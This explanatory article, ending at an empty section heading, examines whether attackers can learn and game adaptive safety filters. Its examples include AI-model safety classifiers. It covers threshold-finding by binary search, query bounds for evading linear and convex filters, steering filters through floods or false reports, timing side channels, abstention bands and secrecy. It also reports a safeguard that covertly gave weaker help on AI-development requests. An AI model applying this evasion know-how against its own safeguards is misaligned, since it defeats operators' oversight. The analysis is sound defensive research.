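# Can attackers exploit adaptive safety filters by watching and gaming their thresholds?

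## What is an adaptive safety filter, and what can an attacker see of it?

An adaptive safety filter scores material for harm, blocks whatever scores above a threshold, and changes its threshold, model or strictness in response to new data. Email providers use these filters against spam, social media companies against scams and violent posts, and AI developers against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Attackers can send an item, see whether it passes, then change it and try again. If the filter changes too, they can watch for the changes and perhaps cause some of them. The question is whether adaptation hinders attackers more than it helps them.

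### A filter with a threshold of 0.70

A hypothetical filter screens requests to an AI model. It scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks any that score at or above a threshold of 0.70. One percent of harmless requests score at least 0.70, and these blocked harmless requests are called false positives. Another 4 percent of harmless requests score between 0.55 and 0.70 and get through. A harmful request that gets through is a false negative. An attacker can disguise a request to lower its score by up to 0.15.

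A harmful request that scores 0.80 can therefore pass, because the attacker needs to lower its score by only a little more than 0.10. A request that scores 0.90 is still blocked, since the best disguise lowers it only to 0.75. Disguise can thus get a harmful request through if its original score is between 0.70 and just under 0.85. The operator can block these requests by lowering the threshold to 0.55, but the filter then stops 5,000 out of 100,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000.

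Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this trade with its filters, which it calls safety classifiers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around harmful requests, where the company deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are likely benign. A jailbreak (an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant to withhold) may then reach only the margin and not the dangerous material behind it. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The first version of the filter blocked almost every biology query.

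Most filters also use more than one number. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free filter for software developers, lists thirteen categories of harm, each scored from 0 to 1. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the filter flags it only for violence. When a filter considers several features together, a surface called the decision boundary separates allowed items from blocked ones, and a threshold is the one-dimensional case.

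### Four ways to adapt

The simplest way to adapt a filter is to leave its scores alone and move the threshold to suit the context. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *FlexGuard* to work this way because platforms disagree about what to remove. X, for example, permits consensual adult material if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities restrict it. FlexGuard gives each item a score from 0 to 100, and whoever deploys it sets the threshold. The score is supposed to track how severe the harm is, which is not quite the same as how likely it is. The deployer can take the threshold from a scoring guide (20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose), or collect a small set of labelled examples, try the thresholds from 0 to 100 and keep the one that performs best.

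F1 measures performance, and is high only if the filter catches most of the harmful items and most of what it flags is harmful. On 2,000 user prompts, FlexGuard with thresholds chosen from examples reached an F1 of 84.0 under strict rules, 83.1 under moderate ones and 78.3 under loose ones. Qwen3Guard, an existing filter, gives a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a score, so the researchers turned its answers into probabilities and chose a threshold for each set of rules. Qwen3Guard then reached 83.0 under strict rules, almost as high as FlexGuard, but only 67.1 under loose ones. So a movable threshold is of limited use unless the scores are meaningful along the whole range. FlexGuard's lead was smaller on AI models' answers, where its worst result was 75.8, against 74.8 for the best competitor.

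FlexGuard's threshold stays where the deployer sets it, so FlexGuard is not adaptive by itself. It becomes part of an adaptive filter when combined with an update rule, a procedure that changes the threshold or model after new observations. Either a program or a group of people meeting after an incident can carry out this procedure.

A second kind of adaptation is retraining on recent material. The threshold can stay at 0.70 while the scores change, so that a request that scored 0.66 last week scores 0.74 today. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026 after Amazon researchers reported a way around it. The new version blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Retraining can also loosen a filter. When Fable 5's filter blocks a biology request, the system hands the request to a less capable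 model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The cybersecurity update took about two weeks and the biology update took several, but retraining can be much faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a filter in commercial use that adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours.

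Strictness can also depend on who is asking and what they asked before. In June 2026, an OpenAI help page explained that an account with many recent cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky may temporarily get extra checks on every request, including those about unrelated subjects. New risky activity extends the period. OpenAI also loosens its filters for people it has vetted. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a programme, Trusted Access, that security professionals can apply for. In the example, most users might face a threshold of 0.70, an account with many recent risky-looking requests 0.55, and an approved laboratory 0.85.

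Finally, an operator can tighten the filter in an emergency. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for violent content from Israel and Gaza and accepted more mistaken removals, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. Anthropic has similarly promised preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

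### What the attacker can observe

Most filters reveal at least whether they blocked an item, and many also give a reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains to developers that a blocked request to one of the company's newer models returns a response marked as a refusal, usually with the category of harm that triggered the filter and a short explanation. If another model then takes over, the response names that model.

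Some filters return the score itself. OpenAI's moderation filter does this so that developers can set their own thresholds. A user of the finished app normally sees only what the app does with the score.

An attacker can also learn from delays. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company may hold back a response while it runs additional checks, and that the response starts normally if the checks find nothing. If the filter in the example ran such a check on every request scoring from 0.55 to 0.70, the pauses would reveal that range, which the verdicts alone would hide because most requests in it eventually pass.

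An attacker can also see sanctions on the account. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI sends an organisation an error and a warning email if its requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and cuts off access if they continue past a set time, usually seven days. It can also block a single end user if the organisation has given that user an identifier. A sanction is a slow and coarse signal because it reflects many requests, and the attacker may not know which of them counted. The attacker also loses the account in the process.

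All of these signals can change from one week to the next. An attacker who gets different answers to the same request in May and July learns that something has changed. Operators often announce these changes. Anthropic, for example, published the dates of both Fable 5 updates and the direction each shifted the boundary. Operators can also withdraw information. A late-July version of OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer includes the passage on what triggers the extra checks.

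An operator could try to hide even the verdict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests about building advanced language models and gave less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible within days. Willison's blog post *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes the company's reason for the secrecy: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". On this reasoning, an invisible filter could be narrower and stop fewer harmless requests. When the company gave up the secrecy, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Anthropic also called the original choice the wrong tradeoff, saying that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them.

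### Learning, gaming and steering

Probing means sending items to a filter to learn from its answers. A learning attacker does not know the decision boundary and probes to find it. A gaming attacker already knows the boundary and changes an item just enough to pass. The same person can do both, first learning the boundary and then gaming it.

The distinction comes from research on strategic classification, which studies how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated decision. In its usual example, loan applicants who know a bank's rule can open extra credit cards to look more creditworthy, though the cards have no bearing on whether they will repay. Most of this research assumed that applicants know the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if they must first learn it, for instance from friends' results.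 They mention a project in Germany that collected credit records from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring agency. So an attacker does not always have to send anything to a filter to learn about it.

The mathematics treats the two sides as players in a game. A player's best response is the action that serves that player best, given what the other player does. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and replies. The bank, or the operator of a filter, leads by fixing a rule $f$. A user who starts with item $x$ then replies with the altered item

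$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_{u}\,\{\, f(u) - c(x,u) \,\}$$

where $f(u)$ is $+1$ if the altered item $u$ passes and $-1$ if it does not, and $c(x,u)$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $u$. Going from blocked to passed is worth 2. So the user looks for the cheapest version that passes, adopts it if it costs less than 2, and otherwise leaves the item as it is.

In the running example, if more disguise takes more effort, a gaming attacker whose request scores 0.80 disguises it just enough to score under 0.70. An attacker whose request scores 0.90 does not bother. Ghalme and colleagues point out that altered items tend to gather around the boundary for this reason, so an operator who looks at the scores may find a suspicious cluster just below the threshold.

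A learning attacker responds to an estimate of the rule, written $\hat f$, which can be wrong in either direction. If the attacker thinks the threshold is 0.75, a request disguised to score 0.74 still gets blocked, because the real threshold is lower. If the attacker thinks it is 0.60, they give up on the request at 0.80 because disguise can only lower its score to 0.65, even though that would have been enough to get it through.

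In a different kind of attack, called steering, the attacker feeds the filter items or reports chosen to move its threshold or model. Only adaptive filters are vulnerable to this. Suppose a filter adjusts its threshold to block 2 percent of traffic, the most that human reviewers can check. A flood of obviously harmful requests would use up that share and raise the threshold, and the request at 0.80 might then pass without any disguise. Steering can also make a filter stricter, for example when a group falsely reports an opponent's harmless posts until the filter learns to block them.

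Adaptation also makes it less clear who leads and who follows, because the operator now responds to what attackers did last. With a fixed filter, the operator sets the threshold once and attackers can study it for as long as they like. Whatever one of them learns about the threshold of 0.70 stays true and can be passed on to others. With an adaptive filter, that knowledge goes out of date, and where strictness depends on an account's history, the probing itself can trigger tighter checks.

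But the filter's adjustments follow an update rule, which may stay the same even while the threshold moves. If a filter tightens after every wave of attacks and relaxes after a quiet month, anyone who has seen it do so twice can predict it. An attacker can then wait for it to relax, or trigger the tightening on purpose and leave the harmless 4 percent to suffer the effects. How much an operator gains by adapting therefore depends on how fast attackers learn compared with how fast the filter changes, and on whether its next change is harder to predict than a fixed threshold is to find.

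## How much does each answer reveal about the threshold?

Suppose an attacker can produce a request with any score and knows only that the example filter's threshold lies between 0 and 1. A request that scores 0.50 passes, so the threshold is higher. The filter blocks one that scores 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75 or lower. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven answers the attacker knows the threshold lies between about 0.695 and 0.703.

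This is binary search. Narrowing a range of width $G$ to a width of at most $\eta$ takes

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{G}{\eta} \right\rceil$$

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. No other method has a better worst case, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, a study of how attackers can search for a way past a filter. Extra precision is cheap, since ten answers are enough to narrow the range to 0.001. Background knowledge helps too. An attacker who assumes that no operator would set the threshold below 0.55 or above 0.85 needs five answers instead of seven.

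If the filter updates and its threshold moves by at most 0.05 in either direction, the attacker's range grows from about 0.008 to 0.108, and four more answers shrink it to less than 0.01 again. The update widens the range only by as much as the threshold could have moved. To make the attacker start over, the operator would have to let the threshold land anywhere between 0 and 1, and most of those settings are useless. At 0.55 the filter already blocks 5 percent of harmless requests. Even if the attacker did have to start over, seven answers would narrow the range to about 0.008 again.

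### When the threshold moves during the search

This arithmetic assumes that the threshold stays fixed while the attacker searches. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) studies a pricing problem in which the target moves. A seller offers an item at some price, sees only whether the buyer takes it, and tries to find the most the buyer would pay, which can change by up to $\varepsilon$ between offers. The attacker faces the same problem, with a request's score as the price, the threshold as the most the buyer would pay, and a pass as a sale.

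Binary search still works. After each answer, the seller keeps half of the range, then widens it by $\varepsilon$ at both ends to allow for the drift. The range shrinks until the halving and the widening cancel out, at a width of $4\varepsilon$. The average error stays proportional to $\varepsilon$. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no method can do better, because even a seller who knew the last value exactly could not tell whether the next move would be up or down. If the threshold moved by up to 0.01 after every request, the attacker could still locate it to within a range of about 0.04.

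But attackers usually want their requests to pass. A request with slightly too much disguise passes but is a little less useful, while one with slightly too little gets nothing. Similarly, the seller loses the whole sale by pricing slightly above the buyer's value. The seller's best plan is to price at the bottom of the range, let the range widen for a while, and then risk a few lost sales to narrow it again. The average loss is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and again no method does better. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.01 leads to a loss of 0.1 per offer instead of 0.01. If the drift is random rather than chosen to frustrate the seller, the loss falls to about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, or 0.05.

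So constant small movements hurt an attacker who games the filter more than the comparison of four answers with seven suggests. The pricing model probably understates this harm, because a lost sale has no further consequences, whereas blocked requests can lead to extra checks or the loss of the account. However, the attacker does not need to know how fast the threshold moves. In the pricing model, the seller can start by assuming that the value hardly moves and double the assumed rate whenever an answer contradicts it, and the bounds stay essentially the same.

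### Filters that weigh many features

The assumption that the attacker can choose scores is less realistic. An attacker can't submit a score of 0.6875, only a text that the filter then scores, and most filters report only the verdict. Nelson and colleagues add that the attacker may see only some of the answers, that the answers may be noisy, and that the attacker may know only some of the features the filter uses. Theorists usually set these problems aside and treat an item as a list of features that the attacker can change at will, so their query counts are closer to a best case for the attacker.

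Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker has to learn about a filter to evade it. Their spammer has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every change makes it less useful to the spammer. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and looks for a passing message whose loss of usefulness is within some factor $k$ of the smallest possible, which doesn't require mapping the filter's whole boundary. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the features then multiplies the queries by some fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square them.

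Linear filters are learnable by this definition. A linear filter gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. If the features can take any value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. The minimum-cost disguise changes only the feature that shifts the total most per unit of cost, so the spammer has to find that feature and then work out how far to change it.

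Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no efficient method can do it in every case. But if every change counts equally, a spammer can still efficiently find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without fully understanding the filter.

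They tried this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. A simulated spammer added or removed words and checked whether the message passed. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the spammer needed a median of 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000, and the longest run took about 6.5 million. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17 percent more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50 percent more. These figures exclude the runs (16 percent for one filter and 28 percent for the other) in which the spammer failed to find even one word that changed the verdict.

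Those counts are far higher than seven. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, and they expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email filters could use far fewer. Still, every query in their scenario is a message to a test account, and an operator is much more likely to notice 10,000 of them than seven.

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to filters for which either the blocked items or the allowed items form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Linear filters qualify, and so does an anomaly detector that allows whatever lies within a certain distance of normal traffic. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a convex set can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding a way past it that requires little change to the attack often doesn't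 take that many.

Suppose the blocked set is convex and the attacker wants to minimize the total change to an item, summed over its $D$ features. If any item with a given total change passes, then so does some item with the same total change in only one feature. The attacker can therefore test whether a given total is enough by checking at most $2D$ items, each with one feature moved up or down, and can use binary search to find the smallest total that works. The best version of this search takes on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, where $L$ is the number of steps that binary search needs for a single feature. Every method needs at least $\max(L, D)$ queries in the worst case, so there is little room for improvement. If the allowed set is convex instead, the number of queries is still polynomial but grows roughly with $D^5$.

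The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how they measure the size of a change. If they use straight-line distance, many small changes count as less than one large change with the same total. Checking one feature at a time is then no longer enough to find the smallest change that passes, and when the blocked set is convex, the number of queries grows exponentially with $D$ at any fixed precision. This result doesn't apply to attackers who can accept a change much larger than the smallest one. Many probably can, because they only need something that passes and still works.

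The number of queries also depends on who chooses them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares an attacker who invents queries with a learner who has to take whatever examples come along. To place a single threshold so that it misjudges no more than 1 percent of ordinary traffic, the attacker needs about seven queries, while the learner needs on the order of 100 random items because only about one in a hundred lands that close to the threshold.

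The advantage persists with more features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recovered a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly from 900 yes-or-no answers, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. If the service had also returned its scores, 65 answers would have been enough, since each score gives the attacker one equation and the classifier has 65 unknowns. The attack still worked when random errors made 40 percent of the answers wrong, though it took about 36,500 queries, or $3.65. But the queries in these tests were arbitrary lists of numbers, which an attacker who has to write real emails or requests cannot send.

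### Declining to answer near the boundary

A filter can also withhold its verdict, for instance by sending the item to human review or asking for more documents. Researchers call this abstaining. An operator who can abstain on only some items has to decide which ones.

Against an attacker who games the filter, the natural items to abstain on and send to review are those near the boundary. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, show this with applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Only those above 0 deserve to pass, and applicants find it worthwhile to fake an increase of up to 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes a passing score, so the classifier wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants. If it abstains on every score between −1 and 1, applicants must reach 1 to pass, which nobody who starts below 0 can do. The classifier then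 accepts no one wrongly, but the quarter who would have cheated still need a review. This wide band is best if a review is less than half as bad as a mistake. Otherwise, a band half as wide is better, and half of the would-be cheats get through.

In the running example, the filter could hold every request that scores from 0.55 to just under 0.70 for review. It would then hold the harmful request that drops from 0.80 to 0.65 instead of letting it through. Only requests that start below 0.70 can get below 0.55, and the filter was not blocking those anyway. The 4 percent of harmless requests that score in the review range would have to wait for a reviewer, which is better for their senders than being blocked outright, as they would be if the threshold dropped to 0.55.

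Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, argues that the same band is the wrong choice against a learning attacker. In this model, a filter answers each query with accept, reject or abstain. Accept and reject answers must be true, so the operator can only choose when to abstain, and may do so for only a limited share of ordinary traffic. The operator fixes the rule before any queries arrive. Attackers know the rule but may not know the boundary.

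Gaikwad's example is a fraud filter that accepts transactions with risk scores below a threshold and may abstain on 30 percent of traffic. It could abstain on each transaction with 30 percent probability, whatever the score. Or it could abstain on the 30 percent of transactions closest to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those are the transactions with scores within 0.15 of the threshold.

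An attacker who wants a transaction just under the threshold accepted can easily get past the coin rule by retrying. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, so at least one of three attempts succeeds about 97 percent of the time. The rule that uses a band around the threshold never accepts such a transaction, however often the attacker tries. Mixing the two rules only slows the attacker down, to about 14 attempts on average if one response in ten comes from the coin rule.

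An attacker learns nothing about where the threshold is when a coin flip decides whether the filter abstains. If the filter abstains because an input falls in the band around the threshold, the attacker learns that the threshold is close to that input. A pause for extra checks can reveal the same thing.

Gaikwad measures the difference in queries. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ordinary traffic on which the attacker's reconstruction disagrees with the filter. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of possible boundaries is by the largest number of items it can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A single threshold has $d = 1$, and a linear filter with 64 features has $d = 65$. In the worst case, a learning attacker needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ queries against the coin rule and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ against the band. For the linear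 filter at an error of 1 percent, this is about 6,500 queries for the coin rule and 430 for the band, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

This gap disappears with a single threshold, as Gaikwad points out, because the ordinary verdicts already allow binary search. An attacker who gets no verdict from the coin rule can resend the request, which raises the number of queries to about 1.4 per verdict. With more features, the gap applies to the worst-case kind of traffic. For linear filters and traffic whose features follow a bell curve, the two rates are the same up to a constant factor.

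For the $d/\varepsilon$ bound, the proof also assumes that the attacker's queries hit the most revealing items about as rarely as ordinary traffic does, whereas the $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ search can query any item. The search narrows the range mostly with accept and reject verdicts, and an abstention just lets it stop early. If the attacker resends some queries, the same search would work against the coin rule. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from who chooses the queries rather than where the filter abstains.

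The fast search also needs a narrow band, about as narrow as the precision the attacker wants. An abstention from the fraud filter's band shows only that the threshold is within 0.15. An attacker could instead find the edge of the band, where acceptances turn into abstentions, and calculate the threshold from it. Gaikwad does not rely on this method because it fails if the edge is blurred or the attacker does not know the band's exact width. But an attacker who only wants transactions accepted needs to find only the edge, and if it is sharp, seven answers locate it to within 0.01.

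The experiments also leave open how much an abstention reveals. Gaikwad trained linear classifiers on seven tasks, including predicting income, telling images apart and detecting toxic comments, and then had an attacker copy each classifier. When the attacker received only labels for random queries, it needed 5 to 200 times as many queries to make a copy with 2 percent error as when each answer also included a counterfactual, the nearest item on the other side of the boundary. None of these tests used abstentions, which reveal far less than counterfactuals. Random queries are also a weak baseline. On the income task, the copy was wrong on 9.5 percent of items after 200 random queries, and on 5.3 percent when a published attack called ActiveThief chose the queries. With counterfactuals, the error was 1.8 percent.

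A separate test on two of the tasks did use abstention, against a gaming attacker with up to 50 queries. The attacker succeeded every time against the coin rule and never against the band. But Gaikwad made the band wide enough to cover about 90 percent of the items in the pool, while the coin rule abstained on 30 percent. No operator could send nine out of ten items to review, so the test confirms that the band blocks what it covers but gives little evidence of how well a band of realistic width would work.

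### What an update gives away

All the results on filters assume the filter stays the same while the attacker queries it. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking about a spam filter that is retrained often: "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" Nelson and colleagues left open whether their searches could succeed against a filter that learns from the queries. Gaikwad suggests that a rule that changes over time, perhaps by resetting at fixed intervals, might defend against both kinds of attacker, but reports no evidence either way.

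An attacker's knowledge of a single threshold remains useful if the threshold has not moved far. The same is probably true of a linear filter if retraining changes each weight only slightly. It is less likely if retraining adds features the attacker has never tested, because the filter's earlier answers contain no information about them.

Tracking the threshold's movements also helps the attacker learn the update rule, which might, for example, tighten the threshold after attacks and relax it after a quiet month. If the threshold moves by at most 0.05 each time, the attacker needs only about four answers to find it again.

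Tightening is easier to notice than loosening. An attacker whose requests score just under the threshold notices at once when it drops, because the filter starts blocking those requests. If the threshold rises, the requests keep passing, so the attacker can only detect the change by occasionally sending a request with a higher score and risking a block. The pricing method of Paes Leme and colleagues includes random checks of this kind, because a seller who always prices low never finds out that the buyer would now pay more.

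Once the attacker can predict the update rule, the size of the threshold's move hardly matters. If the filter uses 0.70 in quiet periods and 0.55 after attacks, a single request that scores 0.60 reveals which setting is active, even though this move of 0.15 is three times as large as the one at the start of this section. An attacker who has just watched a wave of attacks may not need to send any request. If the filter chose unpredictably among sixteen settings in the same range, finding the current one would take four answers.

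## Does keeping the rule secret protect the filter?

An operator who expects attackers to know the threshold can allow for this in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this idea, and much later work builds on that model. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better, so it uses the number of books to decide admissions. Parents can then buy an attic full of unread books, and the number stops being informative.

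The model has two players. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, and Contestant, who can see it, replaces each item $x$ with the best response $\Delta_f(x)$. Jury wants the verdict on the altered item to match the correct verdict on the original, written $h(x)$, as often as possible. So Jury chooses $f$ to maximize

$$\Pr\left[\,h(x) = f(\Delta_f(x))\,\right].$$

The answer is simple if each version of an item has a fixed price, regardless of how the sender arrived at it. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Since passing is worth 2, every sender whose item is less than 2 short of the bar will pay to reach it. Jury therefore decides which original items should pass and sets the bar 2 higher.

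In the running example low scores pass, so the same reasoning lowers the threshold by the maximum disguise of 0.15, from 0.70 to 0.55.

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, this shift doesn't reduce accuracy, because harmless senders respond too. Those whose requests score between 0.55 and 0.70 would disguise them a little and pass, so the filter would still block only 1 percent of harmless requests. Most real senders of harmless requests don't disguise anything, so false positives rise to 5 percent. Dong, Roth and colleagues made this objection about spam in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017). The best classifier in such a model may be accurate only if legitimate senders also doctor their emails, so they assumed in their own model that only spammers adapt.

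The shift also requires the operator to know how much effort disguise takes. When the cost function for that effort is separable, Hardt and colleagues could efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples. With general cost functions, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a weaker goal, showing that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal classifier unless the problem classes P and PLS are equal.

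A rough estimate of what attackers lose by gaming the filter may be enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by making each change to a message. For example, removing a link or a phone number defeats the message's purpose, while adding words loses the spammer almost nothing. In simulations, their classifier beat a standard linear one that ignored gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimated losses were partly wrong.

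### What secrecy is supposed to buy

If attackers do not know the threshold, the operator might not have to shift it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 but attackers all believe it is 0.60. They give up on every request that scores 0.75 or above before disguise, and the range of scores from which disguise can get harmful requests through shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. If they all believe it is 0.75, disguise gets nothing through. As long as attackers do not learn the threshold, the operator can leave it at 0.70 and avoid blocking 4,000 out of every 100,000 harmless requests.

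Platforms reason in a similar way. One participant in the interview study *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that companies avoid transparency because "they are afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding a safeguard from users of Fable 5.

Hardt and colleagues reply that secrecy is not a robust solution, since information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work it out from the verdicts. The binary search in the previous section supports this for a single threshold, which an attacker can find with seven answers. An operator who had relied on secrecy to leave the threshold at 0.70 would then be exposed to the full range up to 0.85. Hardt and colleagues still expected their analysis to show that secrecy is necessary for good performance in some cases.

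### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measured what happens when an organization builds a classifier to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. People respond to their own estimate $\hat f$ of the rule, and the price of opacity is the resulting change in the error rate:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

The first term is the share of wrong verdicts when people respond to the estimate, and the second is the share when they know $f$. If the price is positive, the organization would have made fewer wrong verdicts by publishing $f$.

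A tiny error in estimating a secret rule can have large effects. Suppose a bank approves credit scores of 600 or more, and applicants can each fake up to 50 points. If they all believe the threshold is 599, everyone who starts between 550 and 599 stops at 599 and fails. The real and imagined thresholds give different results for very few original scores, but the mistake affects every applicant who would have raised their score to pass. Overestimating the threshold does less harm, because if applicants believe it is 601, only those who start between 550 and 551 give up when they could have passed.

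In both cases secrecy turns approvals into rejections. Ghalme and colleagues proved that it never does the reverse, because someone who knows the rule already passes whenever passing is worth the effort. The added rejections correct the open classifier's mistakes when the applicants are unqualified, but are new mistakes when the applicants are qualified.

This leads to the paper's condition for when secrecy hurts. Secrecy can correct only the mistakes that the open classifier makes. Suppose the open classifier is wrong about 3 percent of people and secrecy changes the verdict for 10 percent. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 4 points. In general, the price of opacity is positive if secrecy changes the verdict for a share of people more than twice the open classifier's error rate.

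Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with scores that followed a bell curve. The upper half of the population deserved to pass, and people could fake an increase in their scores of up to two standard deviations. Each person estimated the rule from a sample of other people's results. When people had only a few results to learn from, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the rule's error rate. With 100 results, their estimates were almost perfect, but secrecy still added about 30 points, and larger samples barely reduced that.

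They then used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, treating the site's credit grades as the correct verdicts. Secrecy added about 9 points of error when applicants saw few results and about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few results, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were refused. Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could simulate what applicants would learn from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan without changing anything, but all except one of their contacts had been refused. This badly misled the applicant about the rule, and the changes they made as a result led to a refusal.

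Secrecy can also reduce the error. It did so in another artificial population, a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, however many results people saw. The comparison is also somewhat biased against secrecy, because the hidden classifier was designed for people who know the rule. An organization that planned to keep its rule secret could choose a different classifier, and Ghalme and colleagues note that a secret classifier can sometimes beat the best open one. Their result is therefore mainly a warning against designing a classifier for people who know the rule and then hiding the rule from them. In the running example, this would mean lowering the threshold to 0.55 on the assumption that harmless senders will reword their requests, and then not telling them that they need to.

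### Revealing part of the rule

An organization can also publish partial information about its rule. Employers tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, and lenders may say which factors they ignore. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as a truthful hint. People start with beliefs about which classifiers might be in use, and the organization names a set of classifiers that includes the real one. People then rule out all the others and weigh their chance of passing against the effort or expense of changing.

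In one of their examples, candidates' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those who score at least 1.9 deserve to pass. The threshold is 2, and passing is worth faking up to one extra point, but no more. If the organization publishes the threshold, everyone above 1 fakes a score of 2. The 45 percent of candidates with true scores between 1 and 1.9 then pass without deserving to, so accuracy is 55 percent.

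Now suppose candidates think there is a 90 percent chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. Those below 1.8 never aim higher than 1.8, because the extra 10 percent chance isn't worth raising their score by another 0.2 points. They all fail, since the threshold is actually 2. Those already above 1.8 will raise their score by at most 0.1 for the extra chance, so only candidates above 1.9 go up to 2. Accuracy rises to 100 percent because exactly the right people pass.

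The organization can get this result without revealing anything, because candidates already believed the threshold had to be either 1.8 or 2. It benefits from a false belief that it leaves uncorrected, and a single candidate who reports failing with a score of 1.8 could end that benefit.

When people are very unsure of the threshold, partial disclosure can work better than either silence or full disclosure. Suppose candidates who score at least 1 deserve to pass, the threshold is 1.5, and people think it could equally well be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. Suppose also that passing is worth the effort of faking up to one point. If the organization stays silent, nobody fakes anything, because each extra tenth of a point takes a tenth of that effort but raises the chance of passing by only 5 percentage points. Deserving candidates between 1 and 1.5 then fail. If it publishes the threshold, everyone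 above 0.5 reaches 1.5, so undeserving candidates between 0.5 and 1 pass. But if it announces that the threshold is somewhere between 1.4 and 2, the sensible choices are to fake a score of 2, which guarantees a pass, or to fake nothing. Reaching 2 is worth the effort only for candidates who start above 1, and they deserve to pass.

This hint follows from a formula that Cohen and colleagues derived for evenly spread beliefs. It works only if the organization knows what people believe, and for arbitrary beliefs, finding the best hint is NP-hard. Their model also fixes the classifier before the organization decides what to reveal. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the organization choose the classifier and what to reveal together. Disclosure can help there too, though full disclosure is not always best.

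Accuracy counts wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections equally, which may not suit a safety filter. Cohen and colleagues therefore also examined each kind of mistake separately, for a single threshold at least as strict as the true standard. In that setting, publishing the threshold is the best way to avoid rejecting people who deserve to pass. Silence never lets through more undeserving people than full publication does, but partial disclosure sometimes lets through fewer than silence. An unqualified candidate who fears a very strict threshold may aim high enough to clear every possible one. If the organization rules out the strictest threshold, the same candidate may aim lower and fail.

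### When people know only past rules

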